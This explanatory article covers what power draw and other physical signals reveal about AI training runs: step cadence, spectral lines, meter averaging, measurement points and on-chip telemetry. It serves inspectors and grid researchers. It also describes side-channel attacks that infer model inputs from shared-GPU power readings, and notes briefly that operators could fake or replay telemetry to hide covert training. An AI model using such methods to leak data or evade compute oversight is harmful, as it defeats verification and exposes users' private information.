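# What power draw, cooling and other physical signals reveal about AI training runs

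## What is a physical side channel, and what happens inside a training run?

Training an AI model means adjusting its weights, the numbers inside it that determine its outputs, until it performs a task well. This is done on accelerators, which are chips built for parallel arithmetic, such as graphics processing units (GPUs). Training a large model uses thousands of them for days or weeks. *Electricity Demand and Grid Impacts of AI Data Centers* (Chen, Wang et al., 2025) cites an estimate that training GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, took 14.8 days on 10,000 NVIDIA V100 GPUs and used 1.29 gigawatt-hours of electricity. Nearly all of that electricity becomes heat. The chips and their power supplies also emit electromagnetic fields and some sound. All these effects vary with the computation, so a person who measures them can learn something about it without access to the software.

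A side channel is a physical or timing effect of a computation that unintentionally carries information about it. The *Side-Channel Attack* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists timing, power consumption, and electromagnetic and acoustic emissions as characteristics that an attacker could exploit. In a covert channel, somebody sends the information on purpose. NIST's *covert timing channel* entry describes one kind, in which one party varies its own use of a shared resource so that another party notices the change in response time. The same power cable can carry both. A meter on a data centre's feed picks up a side channel if the draw rises and falls because the training software alternates between arithmetic and communication. It picks up a covert channel if a program inside alternates heavy and light work to spell out a password for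 an accomplice at the meter.

The methods for reading side channels came from attacks on cryptographic devices in the 1990s. In 1998 Paul Kocher, Joshua Jaffe and Benjamin Jun introduced simple power analysis, in which the attacker interprets a trace (a recording of one signal over time) by eye, and differential power analysis, which extracts secret values statistically from many traces. In *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2025) point out that neural networks are a different kind of target, because a network may hold billions of parameters while a cryptographic key is short and has a fixed length. Some of the attackers in their survey only measure signals, while others also disturb the hardware, for instance by manipulating its clock or voltage. Some attacks need a probe next to the chip, and others work entirely through software on a machine shared with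 the victim.

### Why computing costs power

A digital chip represents ones and zeros as high and low voltages. To change one into the other, a circuit has to charge or discharge a small capacitance, and that takes energy. Added up over the whole chip, this gives

P = αCV²f + P_stat

where P is the power in watts, C the total capacitance of the logic, V the supply voltage and f the clock frequency, in cycles per second. The activity factor α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of C that switches in a given cycle. P_stat is the static power, which the chip draws even when nothing switches.

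Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, rewrite this law as a price per operation. A chip that completes N operations per cycle performs F = Nf operations per second. Substituting f = F/N gives

P = rF + P₀, with r = α(C/N)V²

Here r is the energy of one operation, in joules, and P₀ is the static power plus all other power not used for arithmetic. Clock frequency does not appear in r and affects it only indirectly, because chips generally need a higher voltage to run faster, and lowering the voltage by 10 percent cuts the switching energy of the same operation by 19 percent. The remaining terms depend on what the chip is doing, so a power trace contains more than a count of operations.

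The energy a chip uses depends partly on the kind of operation it performs. For NVIDIA's H100 accelerator, *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) uses figures of 0.52 picojoules for one 16-bit operation on the tensor cores, the chip's units for matrix multiplication, and 11.68 picojoules for each bit moved to or from main memory. Fetching a single 16-bit number therefore takes about 187 picojoules, as much as some 360 operations. Software that uses each number only once after fetching it spends a much larger share of its energy on moving data than software that uses each number many times.

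The number format also affects power draw, since fewer bits mean less circuitry to switch. In *Dissecting the NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture with Microbenchmarks* (2025), one chip drew about 17 watts with 4-bit numbers, 39 with 6-bit and 46 with 8-bit. A computation that draws less power can still use more energy if it takes longer. On NVIDIA's GB200, ordinary 32-bit matrix multiplication drew less power than a substitute assembled from 16-bit operations, but it took more than twice as long. The substitute was about 40 percent more power-efficient for all but small matrices, according to *Exceeding the Numerical and Performance Characteristics of IEEE-754 SGEMM* (2026).

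The draw also depends on the data. In *Input-Dependent Power Usage in GPUs*, Gregersen, Patel and Choukse multiplied 2,048-by-2,048 matrices on an NVIDIA A100 and changed only the values in them. Power varied by up to 38 percent, while the running time for a given format stayed the same to within about a microsecond. Zeros, sorted values and values with similar bits all tended to draw less. The likely reason, which they offer as a hypothesis, is that similar values flip fewer bits as they follow one another through the circuits, which lowers α in the formula. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (Bhalachandra and colleagues, 2022) reports an even larger gap for larger matrices of 64-bit numbers, with random values drawing 159 watts, or 67 percent, more than fixed ones.

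On newer chips, the data may affect timing as well. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, timed one large matrix operation on an NVIDIA B300 at 31.1 milliseconds with random weights and 18.9 milliseconds with all zeros. A chip lowers its clock speed when it reaches its power limit, so data that takes more power to process could also take longer. But Tao and colleagues didn't record power or clock speed in that run, so the cause is unknown. All these experiments also used artificial matrices. Real weights and activations resemble random values far more than zeros, and the difference between one real batch of data and the next is probably much smaller.

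### One training step

Training repeats a single cycle, the training step, many thousands of times. Each step begins with the forward pass, in which each accelerator runs its share of a batch of examples through the model's layers and compares the predictions with the right answers. The backward pass then works through the layers in reverse and calculates a gradient for every weight, which is how much, and in which direction, a small change in that weight would alter the error. Both passes consist mostly of large matrix multiplications.

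Up to this point, each accelerator has processed only its own examples. In the gradient exchange, the accelerators combine their results, usually through an operation called all-reduce, so that each holds the same summed or averaged gradient. With the common ring method and D accelerators, each one moves about 2(D − 1)/D times the size of the gradient, which is nearly two full copies when D is large. The optimiser update comes last and turns the gradient into new weights. The widely used optimiser AdamW keeps two running averages for every weight, and this part of the step consists largely of reading and writing memory.

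Choukse, Warrier and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA report in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025) that a GPU draws close to its rated maximum power while it computes and can fall close to its idle level while it communicates. *EasyRider* (2026) describes how the accelerators compute, pause and compute again in near lockstep, because the next step cannot start until communication is complete. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026), which draws on experience with such a cluster, notes that their power swings together wherever communication does not overlap with computation. An outsider might therefore hope to measure the run's step cadence, the number of steps it completes per second.

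The four-phase sequence is a simplification. Training software often splits each accelerator's share of the batch into microbatches and runs a forward and a backward pass for each. In the design that Tao and colleagues built, the gradient exchange and optimiser update happen once, after the last microbatch. An older design in the same software stores only a slice of the weights on each accelerator between uses, so it has to gather each layer's full weights again for every microbatch, which spreads communication through the whole step. Mixture-of-experts models pass each token (a word or part of one) through only a few of many sub-networks, and sending tokens to the chips that hold those sub-networks adds more traffic. The run also stops occasionally to save a checkpoint, a copy of its state on permanent storage. Two runs of the same model can therefore leave different traces if their engineers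 divided the work differently.

### How inference differs

Inference means running a trained model to produce outputs without changing its weights, so it has no backward pass, gradient exchange or optimiser update. A language model first reads the whole prompt in parallel (prefill), then generates its answer one token at a time (decode). *The Cost of Context* (2026) gives the usual account, in which arithmetic limits the speed of prefill, which is short and draws high power, while memory traffic limits the speed of decode, which is long and draws less. Measurements for *HAWK* (2026) show this imbalance during decode, when one of the main calculations in each layer used 35 percent of the tensor cores' capacity and 62 percent of the memory's.

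It is less clear whether power really falls during decode. *AIMeter* (2025) recorded a peak nearly 90 watts higher in prefill than in decode for Llama2-7b, a small model from Meta. But *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not* (2026) found that average power was essentially the same in both phases on a laptop GPU and a small embedded one, because memory traffic alone uses a large part of the power budget. In the HAWK measurements, too, power did not closely follow how efficiently the chip computed. These results can all be right, because a peak and an average are different quantities and the chips were different. Duration is a steadier guide than power. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) found that total energy grew in proportion to the length of the output.

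To an observer, prefill looks much like the forward pass of training, since both push many tokens through large matrix multiplications at once. Training and inference differ more clearly in their timing. A training run proceeds at its own pace, whereas inference depends on when users send requests. Chen and colleagues describe inference activity as short, irregular bursts with a strong daily cycle.

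### From the grid to the chip, and from the chip to the air

Electricity drops in voltage several times on its way to the accelerator. In the United States, according to Chen and colleagues, a data centre under 10 megawatts may connect to the grid at about 13.2 kilovolts, and one above 100 megawatts at 115 to 230 kilovolts. On-site transformers lower the voltage to around 480 volts. The current then passes through an uninterruptible power supply, whose batteries supply power during an outage until the generators start, and through distribution units that divide it among the racks of servers. Rectifiers convert it from alternating to direct current, conventionally at 48 volts within the rack. Converters on the server board lower the voltage to about 12 volts, and regulators beside the chip lower it to about 1 volt.

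Delivering the same power at a lower voltage takes more current. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a one-megawatt rack needs about 20,000 amperes at 48 volts. This high current is the main reason designers are moving to 800 volts inside the rack.

Moving air, or liquid in a cold plate on top of the chip, carries heat away from the processor. In a liquid-cooled hall, coolant distribution units transfer the heat from the racks to the building's water loop, and chillers and cooling towers release it outdoors. Song and colleagues stress that these cooling loops respond far more slowly than the workload changes.

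### Sampling rate and spectrum

A digital meter's sampling rate is the number of readings it takes per second. The meter can accurately record only fluctuations slower than half that rate, which is called the Nyquist limit. Faster fluctuations can appear in the recording as slower ones that never happened, an error called aliasing.

Suppose a run completes one step every two seconds, and each chip draws 700 watts for 1.4 seconds of computing and 200 watts for 0.6 seconds of communication. The step cadence is 0.5 hertz (cycles per second). A meter that takes ten readings a second has a Nyquist limit of 5 hertz and takes about six readings during each dip. A meter that takes one reading every 2.5 seconds has a limit of 0.2 hertz, which is below the step cadence. Each of its readings falls a quarter of a cycle later in the step than the one before, so its trace shows power rising and falling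 every ten seconds instead of every two.

A power spectrum of the same recording shows how strongly the signal fluctuates at each frequency. With the faster meter, the spectrum of this run has a sharp line at 0.5 hertz, the rate at which training steps repeat. It also has weaker lines at 1 hertz, 1.5 hertz and further multiples, because the power drops abruptly instead of following a smooth wave. A longer recording separates neighbouring lines better, and a hundred seconds is enough to distinguish lines about 0.01 hertz apart.

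Choukse and colleagues ran into the sampling limit because the reliable power counters on their GPUs gave a reading every 100 milliseconds, too slow to detect a 20-hertz swing. Such a swing completes exactly two cycles between readings, so it could look like a flat line in a series of instantaneous readings.

### What an observer may want to know

A thief or competitor wants the model itself or the data that passes through it. An inspector checking compliance with an AI agreement instead wants to know whether a training run took place and how big it was. Evidence that a signal reveals one of these things does little to show whether it reveals the others.

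The coarsest thing an observer might want to learn is whether a machine is training at all, rather than serving users, running some other program or standing idle. The level and rhythm of its power draw may be enough to tell. Identifying the architecture, meaning the kinds, sizes and order of the model's layers, requires detail within a step, since each layer takes up only a fraction of one. The weights, which are the product of all the expensive computing, are harder still to recover. There may be billions of them, and an attacker needs a signal that depends on individual values, for example to test guesses against measured power (correlation power analysis). An attacker may also target the data, such as a user's prompt or picture during inference or the training examples during training. Mohammadi and colleagues sort the goals of published attacks into architecture, parameters and inputs.

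The inspector is more interested in progress and total computing. To know how far a run has got, the observer needs both the number of steps completed and the number planned, and no meter can measure the second. Total computing is the number of arithmetic operations in the whole run. A US executive order, since revoked, used it as a legal threshold, requiring reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Every operation uses energy, but a power meter measures only P in P = rF + P₀. Kimpson and colleagues point out that the same reading could come from many operations that each use little energy or from a few that each use a lot.

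## What pattern does training leave in power draw?

A training run's power draw follows a pattern that repeats every step, because its accelerators compute and exchange gradients in near lockstep. On a single GPU, this pattern can look like a square wave, according to Oracle's blog post *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes*, and in a large job the waves from neighbouring servers add together.

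Choukse and colleagues point out that power drops when the arithmetic ends rather than when communication begins, so gradient traffic that overlaps with the arithmetic causes no dip.

Power can also dip for other reasons. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) lists stragglers, which are chips that run slower than the rest, and pipeline bubbles, which occur when a model's layers run on several chips and one chip has to wait for another's results. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) distinguishes three typical shapes of power draw: brief dips while the chips synchronise, bursts of computing separated by short idle gaps, and a sustained square wave.

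Asynchronous training methods avoid this lockstep by letting chips update weights without waiting for one another, which would break up the rhythm in power draw. Choukse and colleagues note that these methods have shown drawbacks in accuracy and convergence.

### How fast the pattern repeats

How often training steps repeat depends mostly on how much arithmetic each one contains. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 100 billion parameters that processes 4 million tokens per step needs 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per step. If 10,000 chips each sustain 400 trillion operations per second, the computing takes 0.6 seconds. If communication adds 0.25 seconds, the steps repeat at about 1.2 hertz. Processing four times as many tokens per step would lengthen the computing to 2.4 seconds and move the line in the spectrum below 0.4 hertz.

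Researchers often place the spectral line near 1 hertz, but published values vary widely. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) uses steps of one to ten seconds, or 0.1 to 1 hertz. Choukse and colleagues published a production trace from a large job on H100 servers, in which most of the fluctuation lies between 0.2 and 3 hertz. In *EasyRider*'s separate analysis of the same trace, the largest dips come about 22 seconds apart. They produce a strong peak near 0.045 hertz, which an observer searching only around 1 hertz would miss.

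The strength of each line depends on the depth of the dip and on how much of the step it fills. For an ideal rectangular wave with a swing of ΔP and a high phase that fills a fraction r of each step, the nth line has the amplitude

Aₙ = (2ΔP / πn) · |sin(πnr)|

With r = 0.7, the lines at one, two and three times the step cadence have amplitudes of about 0.52 ΔP, 0.30 ΔP and 0.07 ΔP.

### Ko and Zhu's model of a training run

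Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, wanted to know whether data centres could drive oscillations across a power grid. They had no facility measurements to work from, so they built an artificial load that alternates at random intervals between high and low power. In their model, step i lasts

Tᵢ = 1 / (f₀(1 + ξᵢ))

Here f₀ is the run's base step rate, which is between 0.5 and 1.5 hertz and stays fixed for the whole run. The random term ξᵢ takes a new value at every step from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. In a run with f₀ = 1 hertz, about two thirds of the steps last between 0.91 and 1.11 seconds.

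The high phase fills a fraction rᵢ of each step, which varies at random between 55 and 80 percent. If P̂ is the run's nominal power while computing, the power in the two phases is

P_high = P̂(1 + Δᵢ + η)

P_low = P̂(1 − Δ′ᵢ + η′)

Δᵢ averages zero and Δ′ᵢ averages 0.3, so power falls by about 30 percent during synchronisation. Both vary between steps with a standard deviation of 0.05. The terms η and η′ add fast fluctuations of 2 to 5 percent within the high phase and 1 to 3 percent within the low phase.

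These values rest on different kinds of evidence. Ko and Zhu took the range of cadences from grid-disturbance reports that linked AI data centres to oscillations near 1 hertz, not from timing training runs. The 10 percent variation between steps comes from a study of GPU utilisation, not step duration. Profiling studies of GPUs support the figure of 55 to 80 percent, and measurements in a cloud data centre support the 30 percent drop.

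The depth of the dip is particularly uncertain. *EasyRider* gives a drop of 80 percent for an H100 that switches from computing to communicating, while Ko and Zhu give 30 percent. A job on 50,000 GPUs that draws 35 megawatts while computing would fall to 7 megawatts with the larger drop and 24.5 megawatts with the smaller one. Differences in hardware and in how much communication overlaps with computing could each explain part of the gap.

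Ko and Zhu could not compare their traces directly with proprietary measurements. They report that their traces resemble published ones from Google and from Choukse and colleagues in shape, but differ in dominant frequency. They also report that researchers from Amazon's cloud division and Meta found the behaviour consistent with their experience. This evidence supports the general shape of the traces more than any particular number.

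### Why the cadence wanders

Ko and Zhu draw each step's deviation independently, so long and short steps even out over time. The random timing widens the line in the spectrum but leaves its centre at f₀. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) gives the width as roughly 2πσ²f₀, where σ is the standard deviation of ξᵢ. With σ = 0.1 and a cadence of 1 hertz, the line is about 0.06 hertz wide.

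Real runs also speed up and slow down for longer periods. Every step waits for the slowest GPU, so a single slow component delays the whole job. Kimpson and colleagues cite a study of a production cluster in which such slowdowns lasted for the entire job. Overheating GPUs, congested network links and competition for the servers' CPUs can cut speed by tens of percent for tens of seconds to hours. Temperature changes over the day shift speed by another 1 to 2 percent.

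Whether these changes matter to an observer depends on their size. A 2 percent slowdown moves a 1-hertz line by 0.02 hertz, which is less than the line's width in Ko and Zhu's model. A 20 percent slowdown moves it to 0.8 hertz, more than three line widths away. If the 20 percent slowdown happens halfway through a recording, the spectrum contains two weaker lines instead of one strong one.

To represent this, Kimpson and colleagues multiply f₀ by a factor gᵢ that changes gradually:

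gᵢ − 1 = (1 − θ)(gᵢ₋₁ − 1) + εᵢ

With θ = 0.02, each step keeps 98 percent of the previous step's deviation from normal speed and adds a small random change εᵢ, so a slowdown fades over about 50 steps. A fault that slows a job for hours lasts much longer than a slowdown normally would under this process. Kimpson and colleagues tried a range of drift sizes instead of setting one from measurements.

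### Ten thousand chips, together or apart

Suppose 10,000 chips each alternate between 700 and 500 watts, a swing of 200 watts. If they all switch together, their total power swings by 10,000 × 200 watts, or 2 megawatts. If they switch independently, some are high while others are low, and most of the variation cancels, leaving a typical swing of √10,000 × 200 watts, or about 20 kilowatts. That is 0.3 percent of the average total of around 6 megawatts, compared with 33 percent when the chips switch together.

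The square root appears because the variances of independent quantities add. If one chip's power has a standard deviation of s, the total for N independent chips has a variance of Ns² and a standard deviation of √N·s. If the power of all N chips rises and falls exactly together, the standard deviation of the total is N·s. Synchronised training therefore stands out more against unsynchronised work as a cluster grows.

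Many data centres fall between these extremes. If the 10,000 chips run 100 separate training jobs of 100 chips each, every job swings by 20 kilowatts. Because the jobs are independent, their combined swing is about √100 × 20, or 200 kilowatts. Their cadences probably differ too, which spreads this variation over many weak lines in the spectrum.

The pattern can show up even if the chips don't all switch at exactly the same time. If their timing scatters around the common rhythm with a standard deviation of τ seconds, the amplitude of a spectral line at frequency f is multiplied by exp(−2π²f²τ²). A scatter of 50 milliseconds weakens a 1-hertz line by only 5 percent but almost removes a 10-hertz line.

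Small-scale measurements support the rule. Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, ran two training jobs on up to 16 servers and found that the standard deviation of total power grew in proportion to the number of servers. That standard deviation covers whole sessions, including start-up and pauses to test the model, so it does not isolate the rise and fall in power during individual steps. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) reports that eight servers jointly training an image classifier each drew almost the same power.

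*From Servers to Sites* (2026) simulated inference in a hall of 240 servers, using request times from Microsoft's Azure cloud. The total power draw of a row of racks varied much less than that of a single rack, because the racks peaked at different times. More closely synchronised requests would have weakened this effect. Vercellino and colleagues also cite measurements by Patel and colleagues in a cloud data centre, where training left about 3 percent of the power capacity unused at its peaks and inference left about 21 percent.

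### Measurements on H100 servers

Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024) measured the power draw of a server with eight H100 GPUs at Brookhaven National Laboratory (*Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*). It peaked at about 8.4 kilowatts, below the manufacturer's rating of 10.2. The median draw was 7.92 kilowatts while the server trained Llama2-13b, a language model from Meta, to answer questions about pictures. It was 7.97 kilowatts during a stress test of the GPUs alone, which involves no training, so the power level alone cannot distinguish training from other heavy computing.

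The batch size also has a large effect. Latif and colleagues trained ResNet-152, an image classifier, twice on the same 50,000 pictures:

| | 512 images per batch | 4,096 images per batch |
|---|---|---|
| Median power | 4.68 kW | 6.26 kW |
| Average GPU utilisation | 36% | 77% |
| Duration | 26.8 hours | 5.3 hours |
| Energy | 123 kWh | 30 kWh |

The larger batch kept the GPUs busier, so the server drew more power but used only a quarter of the energy. Each step probably also took longer. If the batch sizes are totals for all eight GPUs, the 200 passes through the pictures took about 19,600 steps in the first run and 2,600 in the second, or roughly 5 and 7 seconds per step. The power trace can't confirm this because Latif and colleagues took only one reading a minute.

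Vercellino and colleagues sampled much faster, every 0.1 seconds, on servers with four H100s each at the US National Laboratory of the Rockies. They read the power through software interfaces to the GPUs and CPUs, so their figures leave out fans and other components. An idle server drew about 420 watts by this measure, and the rated maximum was 3,520 watts.

One of their jobs was fine-tuning Llama-2 70B, which means training the existing model further on new data. The job adjusted only a small set of added weights. Power climbed for about three minutes while the servers loaded the model, then fluctuated rapidly as computing alternated with communication and with transfers between GPUs and ordinary processors. The fluctuations were more pronounced with more servers.

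The other job trained Stable Diffusion v2, an image generator, from scratch. On 16 servers, its power draw ranged from about 12 to 48 kilowatts. Much of this range came from evaluation phases, when the software generated test images to check the model's progress. The largest swings in a power trace may therefore follow the schedule of these tests rather than the training steps.

A power trace can miss detail even when it is sampled quickly, because the chip may average its power before reporting it. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026), a public collection of GPU power recordings, contains fine-tuning traces made with NVIDIA's monitoring tool nvidia-smi. The tool recorded a smoothed average, which flattens peaks shorter than a second. The real swings within a training step can therefore be larger than such readings suggest.

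### How fine-tuning and inference compare

Ko and Zhu model fine-tuning with the same equations but different values. Kimpson and colleagues built a matching model of inference, which doesn't run in steps at a fixed rate.

| | Training | Fine-tuning | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Ko and Zhu | Ko and Zhu | Kimpson and colleagues |
| Cadence | 0.5–1.5 Hz | 0.3–0.7 Hz | None; fluctuations spread over 0.1–4 Hz |
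| Share of step at high power | 55–80% | 70–90% | No fixed phases |
| Average drop in the low phase | 30% | 80% | No fixed phases |

The first two columns overlap because fine-tuning follows the same steps as training, usually on fewer chips. Ko and Zhu give values only for the early stage of fine-tuning. They assume that power later stays high and fluctuates little because the learning rate (the size of each weight adjustment) has fallen. This explanation is doubtful, since a smaller adjustment takes just as much arithmetic.

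Inference also has a rhythm, because a language model produces one token after another, but it is irregular. Serving software adds new requests and removes finished ones at every decode step, so the amount of work keeps changing. Kimpson and colleagues therefore model decode as noise without a fixed frequency and add short pulses at random times for prefill. They chose the sizes of these fluctuations themselves and deliberately made inference noisy. In their simulations, inference power fluctuates more than training power in the frequency range of interest, but its spectrum has a much less distinct peak.

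A busy inference server can draw as much power as one that is training. In tests by Vercellino and colleagues, a four-GPU server running Llama-3 70B levelled off at 2.8 to 2.9 kilowatts once requests arrived fast enough, with occasional sudden drops. The Stable Diffusion job peaked at about 3 kilowatts per server. The daily rise and fall in demand is also an unreliable sign of inference. When Vercellino and colleagues simulated a one-megawatt inference centre, it faded at high utilisation because the servers stayed busy for most of the day.

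### What operators have disclosed about whole facilities

Several companies have confirmed that the swings are large. Choukse and colleagues, who include staff of Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, report that power can oscillate by tens of megawatts within one data centre and that the swing grows in proportion to the number of GPUs. Google reports "unprecedented power and thermal fluctuations" in its machine-learning infrastructure, where large jobs require synchronised computing. In *Monitoring Oscillations from Large Data Centers*, a post for the US Department of Energy, Jenkins (2026) contrasts the coordinated cycles of AI training centres with the relatively constant demand of regular data centres.

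The most detailed public record of a single site comes from a utility. *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior* (Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues, 2026) uses substation measurements to trace swings of 10 to 15 megawatts on a transmission line in Dominion Energy's Virginia network to a 100-megawatt data centre. The swings had looked like a sign of grid instability because they seemed to begin when another line failed in July 2025. The data centre had already been cycling at 0.4 hertz before the failure, and the outage redirected its power onto the one line.

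Mishra and colleagues then examined about a year of data, beginning with the site's startup in June 2024. During the first summer, the site's power cycled at 0.7 hertz, which did not happen again. The most common frequency over the year was 0.2 hertz, and the 0.4-hertz cycle appeared only after almost a year. Each pattern lasted at least several days. The peaks in the spectrum shifted continuously in December 2024 but stayed in place in 2025.

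These frequencies fit a series of training jobs with different step lengths, and the shifting peaks fit a step rate that drifts. But Mishra and colleagues do not identify the programs that were running, so the record cannot confirm either explanation. Electrical equipment can also produce regular oscillations. Cheerla and Yogarathnam (2026) describe another oscillation in Dominion's network in *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?*, at about 14.7 hertz, which the facility's owner traced to the input stage of its uninterruptible power supplies.

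Outsiders lack a long facility-level recording in megawatts and a log of the jobs that produced it. The Dominion record covers a year but has no such log. The trace from Choukse and colleagues comes from a known training job, but according to Vercellino and colleagues it lasts only a few minutes and shows relative rather than absolute power. They add that the largest cloud companies consider facility loads commercially sensitive and rarely release them. In a question-and-answer record from NASPI (2026), a North American initiative on grid measurement, one participant says that data-centre waveforms are "very hard to come by" and that very few from actual facilities are public. Most simulation studies of these swings therefore use artificial load profiles or ones derived from computer telemetry, as Cheerla and Yogarathnam found in a review of 160 documents.

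## Where can the power signal be measured, and how much of it survives?

A power swing in an accelerator travels through cables, racks, transformers and the grid, and a sensor at any of these points could measure it. Sensors close to the chip give finer detail but cover only one card or server. Sensors further out cover a whole site and require less access to its hardware, but they record the combined power draw of all the equipment they cover.

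| Measuring point | Readings per second | Access needed | Who could have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chip's own power sensor, read by software | About 10 to 50 | An account on the machine | Operator, some cloud customers, malware |
| Current probe on a card's supply cable | 10 million in one experiment | Physical access to the server | Operator, inspector, intruder |
| Voltage at a USB or HDMI port | Depends on the sensor | A free port | Technician, visitor |
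| Antenna at a distance | Depends on the receiver | A place near the machine | Neighbour, intruder |
| Rack or facility meter | About 10 | The supply cable | Operator, landlord, inspector |
| A neighbouring tenant's socket | 200,000 in one experiment | A server in the same facility | Any tenant |
| Grid control-room readings | 0.2 to 1 | Utility equipment | Utility, grid operator |
| Phasor measurement unit on the grid | 30 to 120 | Utility equipment | Utility, grid operator |
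| Waveform recorder on the grid | Thousands to tens of thousands | Utility equipment | Utility, grid operator |

### How averaging erases fast patterns

Many meters report the mean power over a window of τ seconds instead of the power at one instant. If the window is much shorter than one cycle of a power swing, the readings follow the swing closely. If the window lasts exactly one cycle, the highs and lows cancel and every reading is the same.

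For a swing shaped like a sine wave with frequency f, the average over the window that ends at time t is

(1/τ) ∫ cos(2πfs) ds = [sin(πfτ)/(πfτ)] · cos(2πf(t − τ/2))

where s runs from t − τ to t. The result is the same wave, half a window late and multiplied by the factor in square brackets. The share of the swing that survives is therefore

|H(f)| = |sin(πfτ)/(πfτ)|

Kimpson and colleagues use this formula for the meter in their simulations. The share is close to 1 for slow swings and falls to zero whenever fτ is a whole number, because the window then contains a whole number of cycles. For a cadence of 0.9 hertz, the formula gives these values:

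| Averaging window | Cycles in the window | Share of the swing that survives | What remains of a 2-megawatt swing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0.09 | 99% | 1.97 MW |
| 0.5 s | 0.45 | 70% | 1.40 MW |
| 1 s | 0.9 | 11% | 0.22 MW |
| 60 s | 54 | Under 1% | Under 0.02 MW |

The one-minute window happens to contain exactly 54 cycles, so in theory nothing survives. At slightly different cadences, up to 0.6 percent would.

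Averaging also changes the shape of the trace. A half-second window keeps 70 percent of the spectral line at 0.9 hertz but only 11 percent of the one at 1.8 hertz, so a square wave looks much smoother. Slower patterns survive longer windows. The dips about 22 seconds apart in the production trace from Choukse and colleagues would keep about 70 percent of their main spectral line even with a ten-second window.

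A meter's averaging window and sampling rate are separate properties, and either can hide the cadence. A meter that averages over 0.1 seconds and reports once a second keeps nearly all of a 0.9-hertz swing, but aliasing makes it appear at 0.1 hertz. A meter that averages over a full second loses most of that swing, even if it reports 20 times a second. In simulations, Kimpson and colleagues could reliably detect training when the meter took at least two readings a second and averaged over half a second or less.

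Averaging does not affect total energy, so slow records can still show how much energy a job used. Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring*, logged 52 servers with four H100s each, once a minute for four weeks, and calculated power from counters that add up energy continuously. Such a log retains almost no trace of power fluctuations near 1 hertz.

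### Readings from the chip itself

The easiest power readings to obtain come from the accelerator's own sensor. On NVIDIA cards, software can read it through an interface called NVML or the command-line tool nvidia-smi. NVIDIA's manual for nvidia-smi lists power alongside temperature, utilisation and clock speed. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) reports that NVML updates these readings tens of times a second. An observer needs an account on the machine but can collect the readings remotely.

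The readings can miss much of what the card does. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, tested more than 70 NVIDIA GPUs and found that on the A100 and H100 the sensor measures power only 25 percent of the time. If it measured for 25 milliseconds out of every 100, it would detect a 300-millisecond communication phase but could miss a 20-millisecond burst. Yang and colleagues compared the readings with those from an external power meter and developed corrections that reduced the error in measured energy by 35 percent on average.

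How much of the signal survives also depends on which power reading is used. With at least one driver version, nvidia-smi reports two for the H100, one averaged over a second and one sampled every 25 milliseconds. By the averaging formula, the first keeps only 11 percent of a 0.9-hertz swing, while the second keeps nearly all of it.

When several customers share one card, its power reading can reveal one customer's activity to another. NVIDIA's multi-instance GPU feature divides a card's processors and memory into separate slices, but the power reading covers the whole card. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on an 80-gigabyte A100. A process without administrator rights, running in a container with access to only one 10-gigabyte slice, could still read the whole card's power through NVML.

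In a separate experiment, Fu and colleagues ran a language model in a larger slice of the same card. An unprivileged process elsewhere on the machine, which did not use the GPU, read the card's power every 20 milliseconds. From these readings they inferred some private information about the text the model had processed. They did not run this attack from inside the restricted container, and they kept other jobs off the card. On a busy card, the reading would combine the power used by several users' jobs. The experiment also tested inference rather than training. A large training run normally occupies whole cards, so an attacker in a neighbouring slice is mainly a risk to smaller jobs.

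Fu and colleagues recount that Linux restricted access to processor power readings after an earlier attack, PLATYPUS, used them to recover encryption keys. Another attack, Energon, identified language models from GPU power and temperature. In response, NVIDIA recommended disabling these readings on GPUs divided into slices and in confidential computing, which protects a customer's data from the cloud provider. But the A100 in the 2026 test still exposed its power readings.

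On-chip telemetry gives an inspector only weak evidence against an operator who wants to cheat, because the operator controls the software that delivers the readings. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that an operator could invent readings or replay a recording of permitted work while a hidden job runs. The telemetry is still convenient for a spy or a cooperative operator.

### Probes, ports and antennas

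A current probe takes readings without using the operator's software. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped one around the positive wires of the auxiliary supply cable of a single H200 GPU. The probe was a Rogowski coil, which senses the magnetic field around a changing current, so they did not have to cut the cable. They recorded 10 million readings a second for five seconds at a time.

Most of that speed was unnecessary. A trial at 100 million readings a second had shown little signal above 1 megahertz, and the AI-related parts were mostly below about 20 kilohertz. When Gargiulo and Kulp cut the sampling rate 256-fold, to about 39,000 readings a second, they could still identify workloads nearly as well.

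The probe responds only to changes between 34 hertz and 30 megahertz, so it doesn't record the average power or most of a swing near 1 hertz. If its response falls off like that of a simple filter, only about 3 percent of a 1-hertz swing gets through. It does record the fine structure within the forward pass, backward pass and optimiser update, and an observer could work out the cadence from how often that structure repeats. To measure total energy, the observer would need a sensor that also responds to steady current, such as a Hall-effect clamp.

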